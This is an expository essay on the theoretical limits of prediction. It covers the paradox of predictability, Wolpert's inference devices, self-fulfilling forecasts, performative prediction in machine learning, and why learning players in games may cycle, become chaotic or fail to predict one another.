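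Undecidability can also arise in a system whose parts are all simple. A Turing machine consists of a tape that stores symbols and a control unit whose response to each symbol can be looked up in a finite table of rules. A universal Turing machine can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can decide for every starting tape whether it will halt. The same could be true of an AI agent that follows a short table of rules while reading and editing a shared document, if the document had no maximum length. With a maximum length, the question becomes decidable, but the number of possible documents grows exponentially with that length.

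## Predictors that are part of what they predict

The program Contrary defeats a checker by doing the opposite of what the checker outputs. A much simpler device can defeat a forecaster in the same way. It is a box with a red light, a green light and a button of each colour, wired so that pressing either button turns on the light of the other colour. Anyone who has to predict which light will come on, and to announce the prediction by pressing the button of that colour, will be wrong.

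### The paradox of predictability

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, express such cases in a few equations. At time *t*₁ a predictor writes down a prediction *P*, either 0 or 1, of the action *A* that another system will take at a later time *t*₂. The prediction succeeds if *P* = *A*. They then assume that the other system learns *P* before it acts and always does the opposite, so *A* = not-*P*. A successful prediction would therefore require *P* = not-*P*, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies.

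Everything in this situation can still be determined. Suppose the predictor prints 0 whenever it finds no solution. Then *P* will be 0 and *A* will be 1, and anyone who knows the design can work this out in advance. The predictor can compute this too, but printing 1 instead would make the action 0. More information about the device would not help, because the predictor already has a full description of how the device responds to each possible announcement.

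An embedded predictor is part of the system it predicts, so the system's rules determine both its prediction *P* and the actual outcome *A*. If *U*₀ is the starting state, then *P* = *g*(*U*₀) and *A* = *h*(*U*₀). An external predictor makes a prediction *P*\* without affecting the system, and is correct if *P*\* = *A*. Together with the first two equations, this makes three equations in three unknowns, which always have a solution. An embedded predictor is correct only if *P* = *A*, which makes three equations in two unknowns. The rules have already fixed both *P* and *A*, and nothing guarantees that they match.

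If the action *A* depends on the prediction *P*, so that *A* = *f*(*P*), the embedded predictor has to solve *P* = *f*(*P*), which is possible only for some functions *f*.

| Response to a revealed prediction | Action if *P* = 0 | Action if *P* = 1 | Predictions that come true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the opposite | 1 | 0 | None |
| Does what the prediction states | 0 | 1 | Both |
| Ignores it and always does 1 | 1 | 1 | Only 1 |

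Most successful predictions by embedded predictors resemble the last row. Astronomers are part of the solar system, and their computers exert a tiny gravitational pull on Jupiter, but Rummens and Cuypers point out that astronomers can safely ignore that pull when they calculate the planet's orbit.

### Secret predictions

A prediction about a contrary person can be correct if the person never learns of it. For example, a neighbour could write down how a contrary voter will vote and hide the note until after the election. A prediction is harder to keep secret if the predictor wants to use it. *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) gives the example of an insurance agent who refuses to cover a driver with a bad record. The refusal reveals that the agent expects another accident, so the driver may take more care and prove the agent wrong.

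Scriven argued that a prediction might fail even if it is kept perfectly secret. If the contrary person knows everything the predictor knows and has a good enough computer, they can repeat the predictor's calculation, find out the prediction, and do something else. Scriven concluded that in this case nobody can make a well-founded prediction that is also correct.

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson pointed out that this argument tacitly assumes both sides can finish their calculations. Each has to work out what the other will calculate. If the person has time for only a million steps, a predictor with enough extra time can follow them all and see what the person does when time runs out, but the person cannot repeat the predictor's longer calculation. With more computing power the person could, but then the predictor might not finish. Lewis and Richardson accept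 that for every predictor there could be a person it fails to predict, but they see no reason to believe there could be a person whom every possible predictor would fail to predict.

Computing speed doesn't matter if the predictor has to announce its answer at a fixed time before the action. The contrary device only has to read one digit and reverse it, so the predictor fails even when Rummens and Cuypers give it unlimited computing power.

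With more than two options, even an onlooker who hears the prediction learns little. If a contrary person can choose among ten dishes and a friend predicts the soup, the onlooker can conclude only that the person will choose one of the other nine. But Scriven notes that a person with *n* options can defeat at most *n* − 1 predictors. If ten friends each predict a different dish, one will be right, though none had good reason to be confident.

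### Disagreements about the cause

Karl Popper argued in 1950, before Scriven, that no predictor inside a physical system could fully predict its own future, even in classical physics. According to Rummens and Cuypers, two of his arguments were that a predictor cannot describe its own act of describing and cannot hold enough information about itself. A third relied on Kurt Gödel's work on mathematical questions that a formal system cannot settle. Popper thought that if a predictor may later face such a question about its own information, it cannot predict whether it will answer. Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could make the predictor print an error message whenever it receives a mathematical question, a response anyone could predict.

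Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, reports that Popper took the impossibility of self-prediction as evidence that the universe is not deterministic. This does not follow, because the box with two lights would work just as well in a deterministic universe. Takács also argues that nobody can predict their own decisions, since learning the prediction changes the brain state it was based on. But a changed brain can still make the same decision. Someone who predicts that they will have coffee tomorrow may still have it after reading the prediction. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, says that adaptive control theory, which engineers use to steer systems while learning about them, refutes the general claim that a prediction cannot allow for its own effect.

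Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, traces the paradox to limits on what an embedded predictor can know. A complete description of the world needs the clause "and nothing else", which no amount of observation from inside the world can establish. Relativity makes the problem worse, because what happens here one second from now may depend on anything now within 300,000 kilometres, and light from most of that region has not arrived yet.

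Ismael is right that an embedded predictor can never rule out all interference, but that does not explain why it fails with the two-light box, whose wiring is simple and fully known. *Free will and the paradox of predictability* (Syrakos, 2024) illustrates the point with a row of five dominoes, the last of which falls unless a heavy block props it up. The predictor must prop the domino up with the block to predict that it will fall, and put the block out of the way to predict that it will stand. No placement of the block gives a correct prediction, even though the predictor knows all the rules and the complete state of this small world.

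Syrakos concludes that the paradox shows nothing about determinism, because the predictor has been given an instruction that is impossible to carry out, like being told to show that a square on a sheet of paper will stay empty by filling it in. The instruction is impossible because the dominoes behave predictably. This seems correct, but the paradox still matters to forecasters, who often have to announce their forecasts to the people whose behaviour they are forecasting.

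Victor Gijsbers argues that the paradox of predictability comes from the halting problem. According to Takács, Gijsbers denies that the predictor has to reveal anything or belong to the same physical world as the agent. If an agent can run the predictor's method on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicts, the method will give a wrong answer or none, even when an observer outside the universe uses it. Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, replies that many cases involve nothing undecidable. A predictor can correctly work out what a contrary device will do and store the answer in memory, and it gets stuck only when it has to announce that answer. Rummens also suggests abandoning the idea of an external predictor, because it is unclear what powers an observer outside the universe would have.

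The two explanations fit different cases. An agent that copies a particular method defeats only that method, as Contrary defeats only its own checker, while a device that reads the announcement defeats every method. An observer who does not announce the prediction, such as an engineer watching the two-light box through a window, can predict the box easily without being outside the universe.

### Wolpert's inference devices

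David Wolpert derived limits on embedded predictors without assuming that anything acts contrary to predictions. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, starts from the set *U* of all possible histories of a universe. An inference device is a pair of functions, *X* and *Y*, on *U*. For a history *u*, *X*(*u*) is the device's setup, including the question it has to answer, and *Y*(*u*) is its conclusion, 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no".

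Let Γ(*u*) be the quantity of interest, such as whether the sky is cloudy at noon. The device infers Γ if, for every possible value γ, there is a setting *x* such that in every history with *X*(*u*) = *x*, the conclusion is "yes" exactly when Γ(*u*) = γ. That is, for every question "is Γ equal to γ?", someone can set up the device so that its answer is guaranteed to be correct. The same definition covers instruments that observe the present and memories that record the past. It is permissive, because it counts even a device that is right by accident.

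Wolpert's first result is that every device has some quantity it cannot infer. The proof uses the question "Will your answer be no?" To be correct, a device would have to answer "yes" exactly when its answer is "no", which is impossible.

The question can also be about the outside world. Each state of the universe in which the device displays "yes" at 11 o'clock leads to some state at noon. Suppose the device is asked at ten whether the universe at noon will be outside the set of all these noon states. If the laws never turn two different states into the same one, answering "yes" at 11 guarantees that the universe will be inside the set, and answering "no" guarantees that it will be outside, so either answer is wrong. Wolpert notes that this holds even if someone has put the correct answer into the device's program. Adding a second device to handle the difficult question does not help, because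 the two together, along with whatever chooses between them, form a single device with a difficult question of its own.

This result rules out a device that can answer every question, but it doesn't prevent good forecasts of the weather, or even of what another predictor will conclude. Wolpert also proved that for every quantity there is some possible device that infers it.

The second result is that no two distinguishable devices can infer each other's conclusions. Wolpert calls two devices distinguishable if every setting of one is compatible with every setting of the other. Suppose Bob has to answer "is Alice's answer yes?" while Alice has to answer "is Bob's answer no?". Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so at least one of them must be wrong.

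One predictor in a system can still predict another, as an example adapted from Wolpert shows. Each square of a grid is one possible history and contains a purple coin and a yellow coin. Bob chooses a row and answers "yes" if the purple coin shows heads. Alice chooses a column and answers "yes" if the yellow coin shows heads. Suppose the two coins match in every square of row 1 and differ in every square of row 2. Bob can then correctly answer whether the yellow coin shows heads by choosing row 1, and whether it shows tails by choosing row 2. Alice cannot do the same for the purple coin, because she would need a column in which the coins always match, and every column crosses row 2, where they differ.

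Wolpert also gives a version with probabilities. Suppose each device has two settings, which people choose independently and with equal probability. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is always right, the product of the two devices' accuracies cannot exceed one quarter. Both accuracies can reach one half, for example, if each device always answers one of its two questions correctly and guesses at the other.

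Both results would hold even in a finite, deterministic universe whose computers could solve the halting problem, so they do not rely on chaos, quantum physics or limited computing power. Wolpert extends them to control. A device controls a quantity if, for any question about that quantity and any possible answer, someone can set up the device so that it forces that answer and its conclusion correctly gives that answer. A device that controls a quantity can therefore also infer it, so no device can control its own conclusion and no two distinguishable devices can control each other's. These results do not rule out a device that forces an outcome without correctly giving it as its conclusion, because such a device does not meet the definition of control.

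### Public forecasts that come true

People who learn of a forecast about their behaviour may act differently because of it. Scriven's example of a self-defeating forecast is the pollster George Gallup's prediction that Thomas Dewey would win the 1948 US presidential election, and the example of a self-fulfilling one is a president's prediction of a depression. It is hard to tell whether a failed forecast defeated itself or was wrong from the start. Gallup's polls, for example, may have been inaccurate.

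*Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (2026) concludes that such reactions make prediction impossible in at least some cases. It also argues that they require agents, because they arise when someone pursuing a goal acts on a belief. The two-light box has no goals or beliefs, so this account does not cover it, although the same equation describes it.

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and the social scientist Herbert Simon, in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*, showed that a public forecast can be correct even if people react to it. Suppose a forecaster announces that a candidate will win a share *p* of the vote. Some supporters become complacent and stay at home, and the candidate actually wins 0.6 − 0.3*p*. An announcement of 50 per cent then produces 45 per cent, and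 an announcement of 45 per cent produces 46.5 per cent. To find a forecast that comes true, the forecaster solves

*p* = 0.6 − 0.3*p*, which gives *p* = 0.6/1.3, or about 46.2 per cent.

A correct forecast exists whenever the result *f*(*p*) changes continuously with the announced forecast *p*. Since both lie between 0 and 1, the difference *f*(*p*) − *p* is at least zero when *p* = 0 and at most zero when *p* = 1. The difference is continuous, so it must equal zero for some *p*, and that forecast is correct. For forecasts of several quantities at once, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

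The argument fails for the two-light box because the box allows only two announcements, with nothing between them. Letting the predictor announce a probability may help, depending on how the person responds. Scriven thought that a contrary person could also defeat a statistical forecast. If the forecast is that the person will choose from the first half of the options *r* per cent of the time, the person can choose from it 100 − *r* per cent of the time. But this response is continuous, and a forecast of 50 per cent comes true. To defeat every forecast, the person's behaviour has to jump, for example by always choosing from the first half if *r* is below 50 and never doing so otherwise.

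A group of contrary agents can be easier to forecast than a single one. For example, each of 1,000 lights might come on only if the announced share of lights that will be on is below that light's own threshold. If the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, an announcement of 50 per cent turns on 500 lights and is correct. If every light has a threshold of 50 per cent, any announcement below 50 per cent turns on all the lights and any other announcement turns on none, so no announcement is correct. In an election, the share of votes can only change by whole votes, so an exactly correct forecast may not exist. But if no two voters change their minds at the same forecast, some forecast is within one vote of the result.

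Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon proved that a correct forecast exists, but to find it a forecaster has to know how people would react to forecasts that nobody has yet published. There may also be several correct forecasts. Suppose a newspaper announces that a share *p* of a bank's customers will withdraw their money, and the share who then do so is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. An announcement of 0, 50 or 100 per cent would come true. These three forecasts are equally accurate, but the newspaper's choice among them may determine whether the bank survives.

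### Models that learn from the effects of their own predictions

Election forecasters get few chances to learn how people react to their forecasts, but a lender or a navigation app makes new predictions constantly and can use the results to update its model. Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt analysed this situation in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. Repeated retraining means choosing the model that best fits the data people produced in response to the previous model, putting it into use, and starting again. A model is performatively stable if it is already the best fit to the data people produce in response to it, so that retraining leaves it unchanged.

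In the election example, suppose the same electorate votes repeatedly and the forecaster always announces the last result as the next forecast. If the first forecast is 50 per cent, the next three are 45, 46.5 and 46.05 per cent. Each error is three tenths the size of the one before and in the opposite direction, so the forecasts settle at about 46.2 per cent without the forecaster needing to know the formula.

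If people react strongly enough to a prediction, repeatedly updating it from the results can move it away from the value that would come true. Suppose an app predicts that a road will take *p* minutes, and many drivers avoid the road when the prediction is high, so that the actual time is 75 − 1.5*p* minutes. A prediction of 30 minutes would come true. But if the app first predicts 32 minutes and then always predicts the most recent actual time, its next predictions are 27, 34.5 and 23.25 minutes, each further from 30 than the one before.

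Perdomo and colleagues proved a general condition under which retraining settles. Let ε measure how much the data change when the model changes. The model's loss measures how bad its predictions are. Let γ be a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves as the model changes, and β an upper bound on how quickly its slope changes with the model or the data. If ε < γ/β, retraining approaches a single stable model from any starting point, and the distance from that model shrinks by at least a constant factor each time. When the model predicts one number and the loss is half the squared error, γ and β are both 1, so the condition is that changing the prediction by one unit changes the average outcome by less than one unit. The outcome changes by 0.3 units in the voter example, which meets the condition, and by 1.5 units in the driver example, which does not.

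Retraining can also settle when this condition fails, but where it settles may depend on where it starts. In the bank example, if the newspaper first announces 40 per cent and then always announces the last result, withdrawals fall to 35 per cent, then 28, and eventually to almost nothing. If it starts at 60 per cent, they rise to 65, then 72, and eventually almost everyone withdraws.

A stable model may not be the most accurate one. Suppose a lender charges higher interest when it predicts more defaults, and the higher payments cause some borrowers to default. If it predicts a default rate *p*, the actual rate is 0.1 + 0.5*p*. A prediction of 20 per cent is stable, because 20 per cent of borrowers then default. If the error on each loan is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment), the average error is 0.16. If the lender instead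 predicted that nobody would default, 10 per cent would, and the average error would be 0.10. The error is lower even though the predicted rate is wrong, because individual outcomes are easier to predict when fewer borrowers default.

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest error on the data it produces. They proved, under similar conditions, that stable and optimal models are close together if people react only weakly. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic showed in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) that stable models can be far from optimal when people react more strongly, and identified conditions that allow an efficient search for the optimal model. A lender that only retrains on the latest data will not find the optimal model, because retraining treats those data as fixed and ignores how borrowers would respond to a different model.

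Even an optimal model minimises only the loss its designers chose, usually prediction error. Forecasts of a 0 per cent and a 100 per cent chance that the bank will fail both have no error, but the bank fails after the second. A designer who cares about what happens to the bank has to include that in the loss, and the model then influences people's behaviour as well as predicting it.

Several predictors may also forecast the same outcome, with each one's predictions changing the data the others learn from. In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) proved for a model of this kind that the predictions settle if the predictors make small enough updates, but can become chaotic if the updates are larger.

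## Agents that learn from one another

Agents that learn from experience can make one another's forecasts wrong, even if the forecasts are never published, because each agent acts on its own forecast and the others adjust to what they see it do. Game theory is the study of decisions like these, in which one agent's best choice depends on what the others choose.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, Anna and Ben each put down a coin at the same time, heads or tails up. If the coins match, Ben pays Anna a dollar, and if they differ, Anna pays Ben a dollar. A game consists of players, the moves open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of moves. A strategy is a player's rule for choosing moves, and it is mixed if the player chooses at random with certain probabilities.

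An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads with probability one half. If Anna played heads 60 per cent of the time, Ben would do best to play tails every time, and Anna would then want to switch to tails. If either player chooses heads with probability one half, the other wins half the rounds on average whatever they do.

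Economists often use equilibria as predictions. Even if Anna and Ben play their equilibrium, it gives only the odds of their next moves, and nobody can predict better than that if they really choose at random. It is also unclear why they would play it. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, give the example of a rock, paper, scissors player whose opponent has usually chosen rock. That player might naturally choose paper, although the equilibrium is to choose each move equally often. A common answer is that players learn to play the equilibrium, but whether they do depends on the game and on how they learn.

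### Learning in circles

A learning rule determines how a player's strategy changes with experience. Suppose Anna and Ben each choose the move that would have won against the other's last one. If both start with heads, Anna stays with heads and Ben switches to tails. Anna then switches to tails, Ben switches back to heads, and Anna does the same, so after four rounds they are back where they started. Each coin has shown heads twice and each player has won twice, so the averages match the equilibrium. But the moves are not random, and an onlooker who knows the rule can predict all of them.

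The circling continues even when players have longer memories. In fictitious play, each player assumes that the other will play heads as often in future as in the past, and chooses the best reply to that. Suppose both choose heads whenever the record is tied. Anna then plays 3 heads, 7 tails, 11 heads, 15 tails and so on, each run four rounds longer than the one before. After 20,100 rounds she has played heads 49.5 per cent of the time, but her last 399 moves were all tails. Ben predicts her next move from her whole record, so he still considers heads and tails almost equally likely.

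Researchers often study a smoother rule, the replicator dynamics. Strategies change continuously, and a move gains probability in proportion to its advantage over the player's average payoff. If *x* and *y* are the probabilities that Anna and Ben play heads, then

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(4*y* − 2) and d*y*/d*t* = −*y*(1 − *y*)(4*x* − 2).

The product *x*(1 − *x*)*y*(1 − *y*) therefore never changes. It equals 1/16 at the equilibrium and less everywhere else, so players who start away from the equilibrium circle it forever without reaching it. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) proves a general version for two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If some equilibrium uses every move, then under a family of standard learning rules, play from almost any starting point repeatedly returns close to where it began. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network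 Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) compares the constant quantity to the energy of a physical system and notes that such play becomes more predictable over time because it approximately repeats.

In some games even the averages never settle. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found one, with three moves per player, in which fictitious play does not converge to equilibrium. According to *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026), this result upset a widely held belief that learning was the natural justification for equilibrium. In matching pennies, each run of heads or tails is only slightly longer than the one before, so it makes up a shrinking share of the record. In Shapley's game the cycles lengthen exponentially, so the latest one always makes up a large share of the record and the averages keep shifting.

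### Why rational players may never learn to predict each other

Simple rules like these may fail because the players are naive. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) asked whether perfectly rational players could do better. In their version of matching pennies, the winner gets a treat instead of a dollar. Ben buys Anna an ice cream if both coins show heads and a milk shake if both show tails. If the coins differ, Anna buys Ben a coke when hers shows heads and a bag of chips when it shows tails. Neither knows how much the other likes the treats.

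Suppose first that the players care only about the next round, and that Anna predicts from Ben's past moves that he will play tails. She will certainly play tails. If Ben predicts well, he expects this and certainly plays heads, so Anna's prediction was wrong. The two players' confident predictions cannot both be right. If both players predict well, at least one of them must therefore be about to choose at random.

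A rational player chooses at random only if both moves are exactly equally good. Suppose Ben predicts that Anna will play heads with probability 0.127. For him to be indifferent, his tastes must satisfy

0.127 × (buying a cone) + 0.873 × (eating chips) = 0.127 × (drinking coke) + 0.873 × (buying a shake),

where each bracket stands for how much he values that outcome. His tastes could be any real numbers within some range, and he formed them before the game began. His prediction depends on his initial beliefs and the moves so far, which allow only finitely many predictions at any point. The probability that his tastes fit one of them exactly is zero. In every round, then, at least one player is predicting badly.

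Patient players are harder to analyse because they might coordinate on patterns that involve no randomness. Foster and Young show that if both players predicted well for a long stretch, neither could expect to gain much from the rest of the game, since one player's winnings nearly equal the other's losses. But if one player's next move were almost certain, the other could easily profit from it. Both would therefore have to choose at random for many rounds in a row, which again requires exact ties that have probability zero.

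Their theorem rests on the following assumptions:

- Two players repeat a game that is almost zero-sum. In the exact zero-sum version, every equilibrium uses all the moves at random.
- Small random amounts, drawn once from a continuous distribution, make the actual payoffs differ slightly from that version. Both players know the distribution, but each knows only their own payoffs.
- Both players are perfectly rational and value later rounds less than earlier ones.
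- They see every move and have no other information about each other.

For almost every draw of the payoffs, it is then certain that at least one player never learns to predict and that play does not come close to equilibrium. A player learns to predict if the average squared gap between their forecasts and the opponent's actual probabilities shrinks to zero. The result holds whatever the players believe at the start and however they update. *The possible and the impossible in multi agent learning* calls it an "uncertainty principle" for strategic interaction.

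The theorem limits the players more than it limits an onlooker. Foster and Young note that an observer may find regularities in average behaviour, as with fictitious play. An observer who knew both players' payoffs and beliefs could do much better and predict every move exactly, because a rational player who cares only about the next round almost always has one best move. The argument also depends on perfect rationality, because a player who tosses a coin whenever two moves are nearly equal in value does not need an exact tie to randomise.

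### When players can learn to predict

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players in a repeated game can learn to predict one another. Each player starts with prior probabilities for the strategies the others might be using, and updates them by Bayes's rule as the game goes on. Kalai and Lehrer required the priors to contain a "grain of truth", meaning that every player's prior gives some probability, however small, to the strategies the others are actually using. If this condition holds, the players' predictions become accurate and their play comes close to an equilibrium of the repeated game.

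A small probability is enough because evidence multiplies it. Suppose Ben always plays heads, and Anna gives this a probability of one in a thousand and otherwise believes that he tosses a fair coin. Each head doubles the odds that he always plays heads, so after 20 heads they are about 1,000 to 1. If she had given that possibility zero probability, no number of heads would have changed her mind.

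The condition is hard to meet because each player's strategy depends on beliefs about the other. Suppose Anna and Ben each believe that the other is tossing a coin with some fixed bias. As they learn, each almost always has one best move, which is heads in some rounds and tails in others. Neither is tossing a coin, so each uses a strategy that the other has ruled out. John Nachbar argued that in games like this it is hard to find any plausible beliefs that avoid the problem.

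Kalai and Lehrer gave a small example, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which neither player rules out the strategy the other actually uses. In each round, a player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each player believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round or until someone defects, and will then defect for ever. The best reply to such beliefs is a strategy of the same kind, which the other player already considers possible.

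Wyeth and colleagues extend this from a small set of strategies to every strategy a computer can carry out. If Anna's program predicts Ben by simulating him, and Ben's program does the same with Anna, the result is an infinite regress and neither program finishes. To avoid this, Wyeth and colleagues give all players access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions such as "will this program play heads with probability above one half?", even about programs that use the oracle.

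A contrary program could query the oracle about which move it is more likely to make and then make the other one. The oracle answers such a query at random, with equal chances, so the program plays each move with probability one half and neither answer is false. With the oracle's help, a player can hold beliefs about every strategy in the set and compute a best reply that is itself in the set. The grain of truth condition then holds, and play in a known repeated game approaches an equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues prove a similar result for games whose rules the players do not know, provided the players use Thompson sampling. A player using this method repeatedly picks one hypothesis at random, weighted by current belief, and acts for a while as if it were true.

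This does not contradict Foster and Young, because the set-up excludes payoffs that vary by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also adjust probabilities so that two moves have exactly equal value, a tie that random payoffs almost never produce.

The proof shows that consistent beliefs are possible, but it is far from a practical method. A computer can approximate some reflective oracles through guesses that eventually converge, but nobody can tell how close the current guess is. All the players must also share the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for real people, though they tentatively suggest it might suit members of a common culture. Even successful learning would not let anyone predict the next coin in ordinary matching pennies, because players who care mostly about the present learn that the other is choosing at random with equal chances.

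### Random games with many moves

Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, studied what usually happens when players have many moves. They simulated two-player games with 50 moves each, drew the payoffs at random, and kept them fixed while the players learned. Each player has a score *Q*ᵢ for every move *i*, and plays it with probability

*x*ᵢ = exp(*βQ*ᵢ) / Σₖ exp(*βQ*ₖ).

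At each step the score changes to

(1 − *α*) × *Q*ᵢ + the average payoff of move *i* against the opponent's current strategy.

The number *β* measures how strongly players favour moves with high scores. If it is zero, all moves are equally likely. The number *α* measures how quickly players forget past steps. At *α* = 1 only the latest step counts, and at *α* = 0 the whole past counts equally. Galla and Farmer also varied the correlation between the two players' payoffs, Γ, which is −1 when their interests are directly opposed, 0 when their payoffs are unrelated and 1 when their interests coincide.

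Play usually settled on fixed strategies when interests were almost directly opposed and memories were short. When payoffs were unrelated and memories were long, it usually cycled or became chaotic. In the most complicated cases, a move could have a probability as low as 10⁻⁷² for a long time and then suddenly become likely. Play could also look irregular for a long time and then abruptly settle. When interests are aligned and memories are long, play can settle on many different combinations of strategies, so a forecaster has to know the starting strategies to predict which one.

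Strategies that have stopped changing are not necessarily an equilibrium. At that point, each move's score equals its average payoff divided by *α*, so the probabilities depend on the payoffs multiplied by *β*/*α*. If *α* is large compared with *β*, players are easy to predict because they choose almost evenly among their moves whatever the payoffs are.

The learning rule is deterministic, so an observer with exact data could still compute the next steps of a chaotic game, up to a horizon set by its Lyapunov exponent. Prediction is harder for the players, who see only the past. In simple chaos, they could find an earlier moment that resembles the present and check what followed. When the motion has many independent directions, similar moments recur too rarely to appear in a record of any reasonable length. Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games therefore cannot be learned by any method.

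Learning is less likely to settle in games with more players. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, calculated the region of *α*/*β* and Γ values in which learning reaches the same resting point from every start when the number of moves is very large. This region shrinks to zero as the number of players grows. With two players whose interests are directly opposed, chaos appears only as *α*/*β* approaches zero, but with three or more it occurs over a range of values. If interests are aligned, learning outside the region has several possible resting points instead of becoming chaotic. Simulations can check these results only for small games, since a game with ten players and ten moves each has 10¹¹ payoffs.

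Sanders and colleagues propose using *α*/*β*, Γ and the number of players as guides to whether learning will settle. Engineers use a single quantity, the Reynolds number, in a similar way to judge whether a flow will be turbulent, without predicting any individual eddy.

### Learning that imitates a computer

Learning in specially built games can be more complicated than is typical in random games. *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2021) proved that replicator dynamics in two-player games can approximate essentially any smooth dynamical system, including Lorenz's chaotic equations. *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2022) proved that these dynamics can also carry out any computation.

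Andrade and colleagues started from other mathematicians' equations for a point whose motion on a 17-dimensional sphere simulates a universal Turing machine. Each starting tape corresponds to a starting point, and the machine halts with a particular output exactly when the point enters a particular region. They converted these equations into a game whose payoffs make the players' probabilities follow the same path in different coordinates. An algorithm that could always determine whether play will enter a given region would therefore solve the halting problem, so the question is undecidable.

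The result covers very unusual games. Both players have the same payoffs and start with the same strategy. The upper bound on the number of moves is about 10¹⁷, although Andrade and colleagues expect far fewer to be enough. Strategies also have to change continuously and with unlimited precision. Because errors accumulate in multiplicative weights, the round-by-round version of the replicator dynamics, the researchers could make it imitate only computations whose length is limited in advance. They left open whether it can imitate all computations. On a real computer, which stores probabilities with finitely many digits, the prediction question is decidable in principle.

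Andrade and colleagues also conclude that no algorithm can always tell whether learning converges to an equilibrium, reasoning that this is a special case of whether it reaches a given region. Their conclusion needs a further argument, because a special case of an undecidable question can be decidable. The regions in their proof represent halted computations and need not contain any equilibria.

### How real games differ from random ones

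In a random game, the payoff for one combination of moves gives no clue to the payoff for any other. Real games usually have more structure. A shop that raises a price by a penny earns nearly the same profit. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) reports that most proofs of convergence cover a few structured classes of game. In a potential game, a single quantity rises whenever any player gains by changing their own move, so learning can move towards a maximum of that quantity. Other proofs cover two-player games in which one player has only two moves, and two-player zero-sum games, though in matching pennies perhaps only the average of play over time converges.

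*A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues, 2017) analyses how learning unfolds in every type of game with two players and two moves each. Learning fails to settle if the best replies form a cycle, as in matching pennies, and the players adapt quickly enough. Of the 16 possible ways to rank the payoffs that each player compares, only two produce such a cycle, which amounts to one game in eight if the payoffs are independent random draws. In the other games, fast learners soon settle at or near an equilibrium.

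Even in a potential game, learning may fail to settle if players react too strongly. Suppose drivers choose between two roads every day, and a share *x* takes the first. The delay is proportional to 0.3*x* on the first road and 0.7(1 − *x*) on the second, so the delays are equal when 70 per cent take the first. Under multiplicative weights, the next day's share is

*x* / (*x* + (1 − *x*) exp(*a*(*x* − 0.7))),

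where *a* is the number of drivers multiplied by how strongly each responds to delays. Metaxas and Sapsis (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events*, give the condition for this kind of model to settle, which here is that *a* must be no more than about 9.5. At *a* = 20, starting from a share of 60 per cent, the traffic falls into a three-day cycle in which roughly 13, 100 and 97 per cent of drivers take the first road. Other large values of *a* produce chaos.

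If a city doubles in size and its drivers respond to delays as strongly as before, a stable traffic pattern could therefore become unstable. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) notes that the standard proofs of convergence avoid this by assuming that each driver responds less as the population grows. The paper argues that if drivers respond normally to the delays they experience, traffic will instead oscillate or become chaotic.

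It is also uncertain how closely the learning rules match the way real players learn. Rules like Galla and Farmer's fit people's behaviour in simple laboratory games fairly well, and the fitted values suggest that people may learn near or inside the chaotic region. But most of those experiments used games with few moves, and the best-fitting values vary greatly from game to game. Another objection is that a player who noticed a cycle would exploit it and so end it. Pangallo and colleagues reply that spotting the pattern takes effort, and that competition between forecasting methods can also produce complicated behaviour. They propose testing for cycles in experiments by checking whether a player's successive moves are more alike than independent random choices would be.

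At a first-order Nash equilibrium, no player has a first-order gain from a small change of strategy. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (2026) proves that in some games no continuous learning process can both stay still at every such equilibrium and draw play uniformly towards the whole set of them.

### Guarantees about average play

Averages can be predictable even when individual moves are not. In the road example, the average share on the first road approaches 70 per cent whether the daily share settles, cycles or becomes chaotic. *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate long-run averages of payoffs and total costs in chaotic games of this kind.

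Average costs can exceed their equilibrium value even when the average share of drivers on each road matches the equilibrium. In the three-day cycle at *a* = 20, the average delay per driver is nearly 80 per cent higher than if 70 per cent of drivers took the first road every day, because a crowded day adds more delay than a quiet one saves. Bielawski and colleagues prove that the long-run average of any cost that curves upwards in this way is at least as high as its equilibrium value. They also find that some versions of the game have several sets of long-run statistics, and the starting state determines which one applies.

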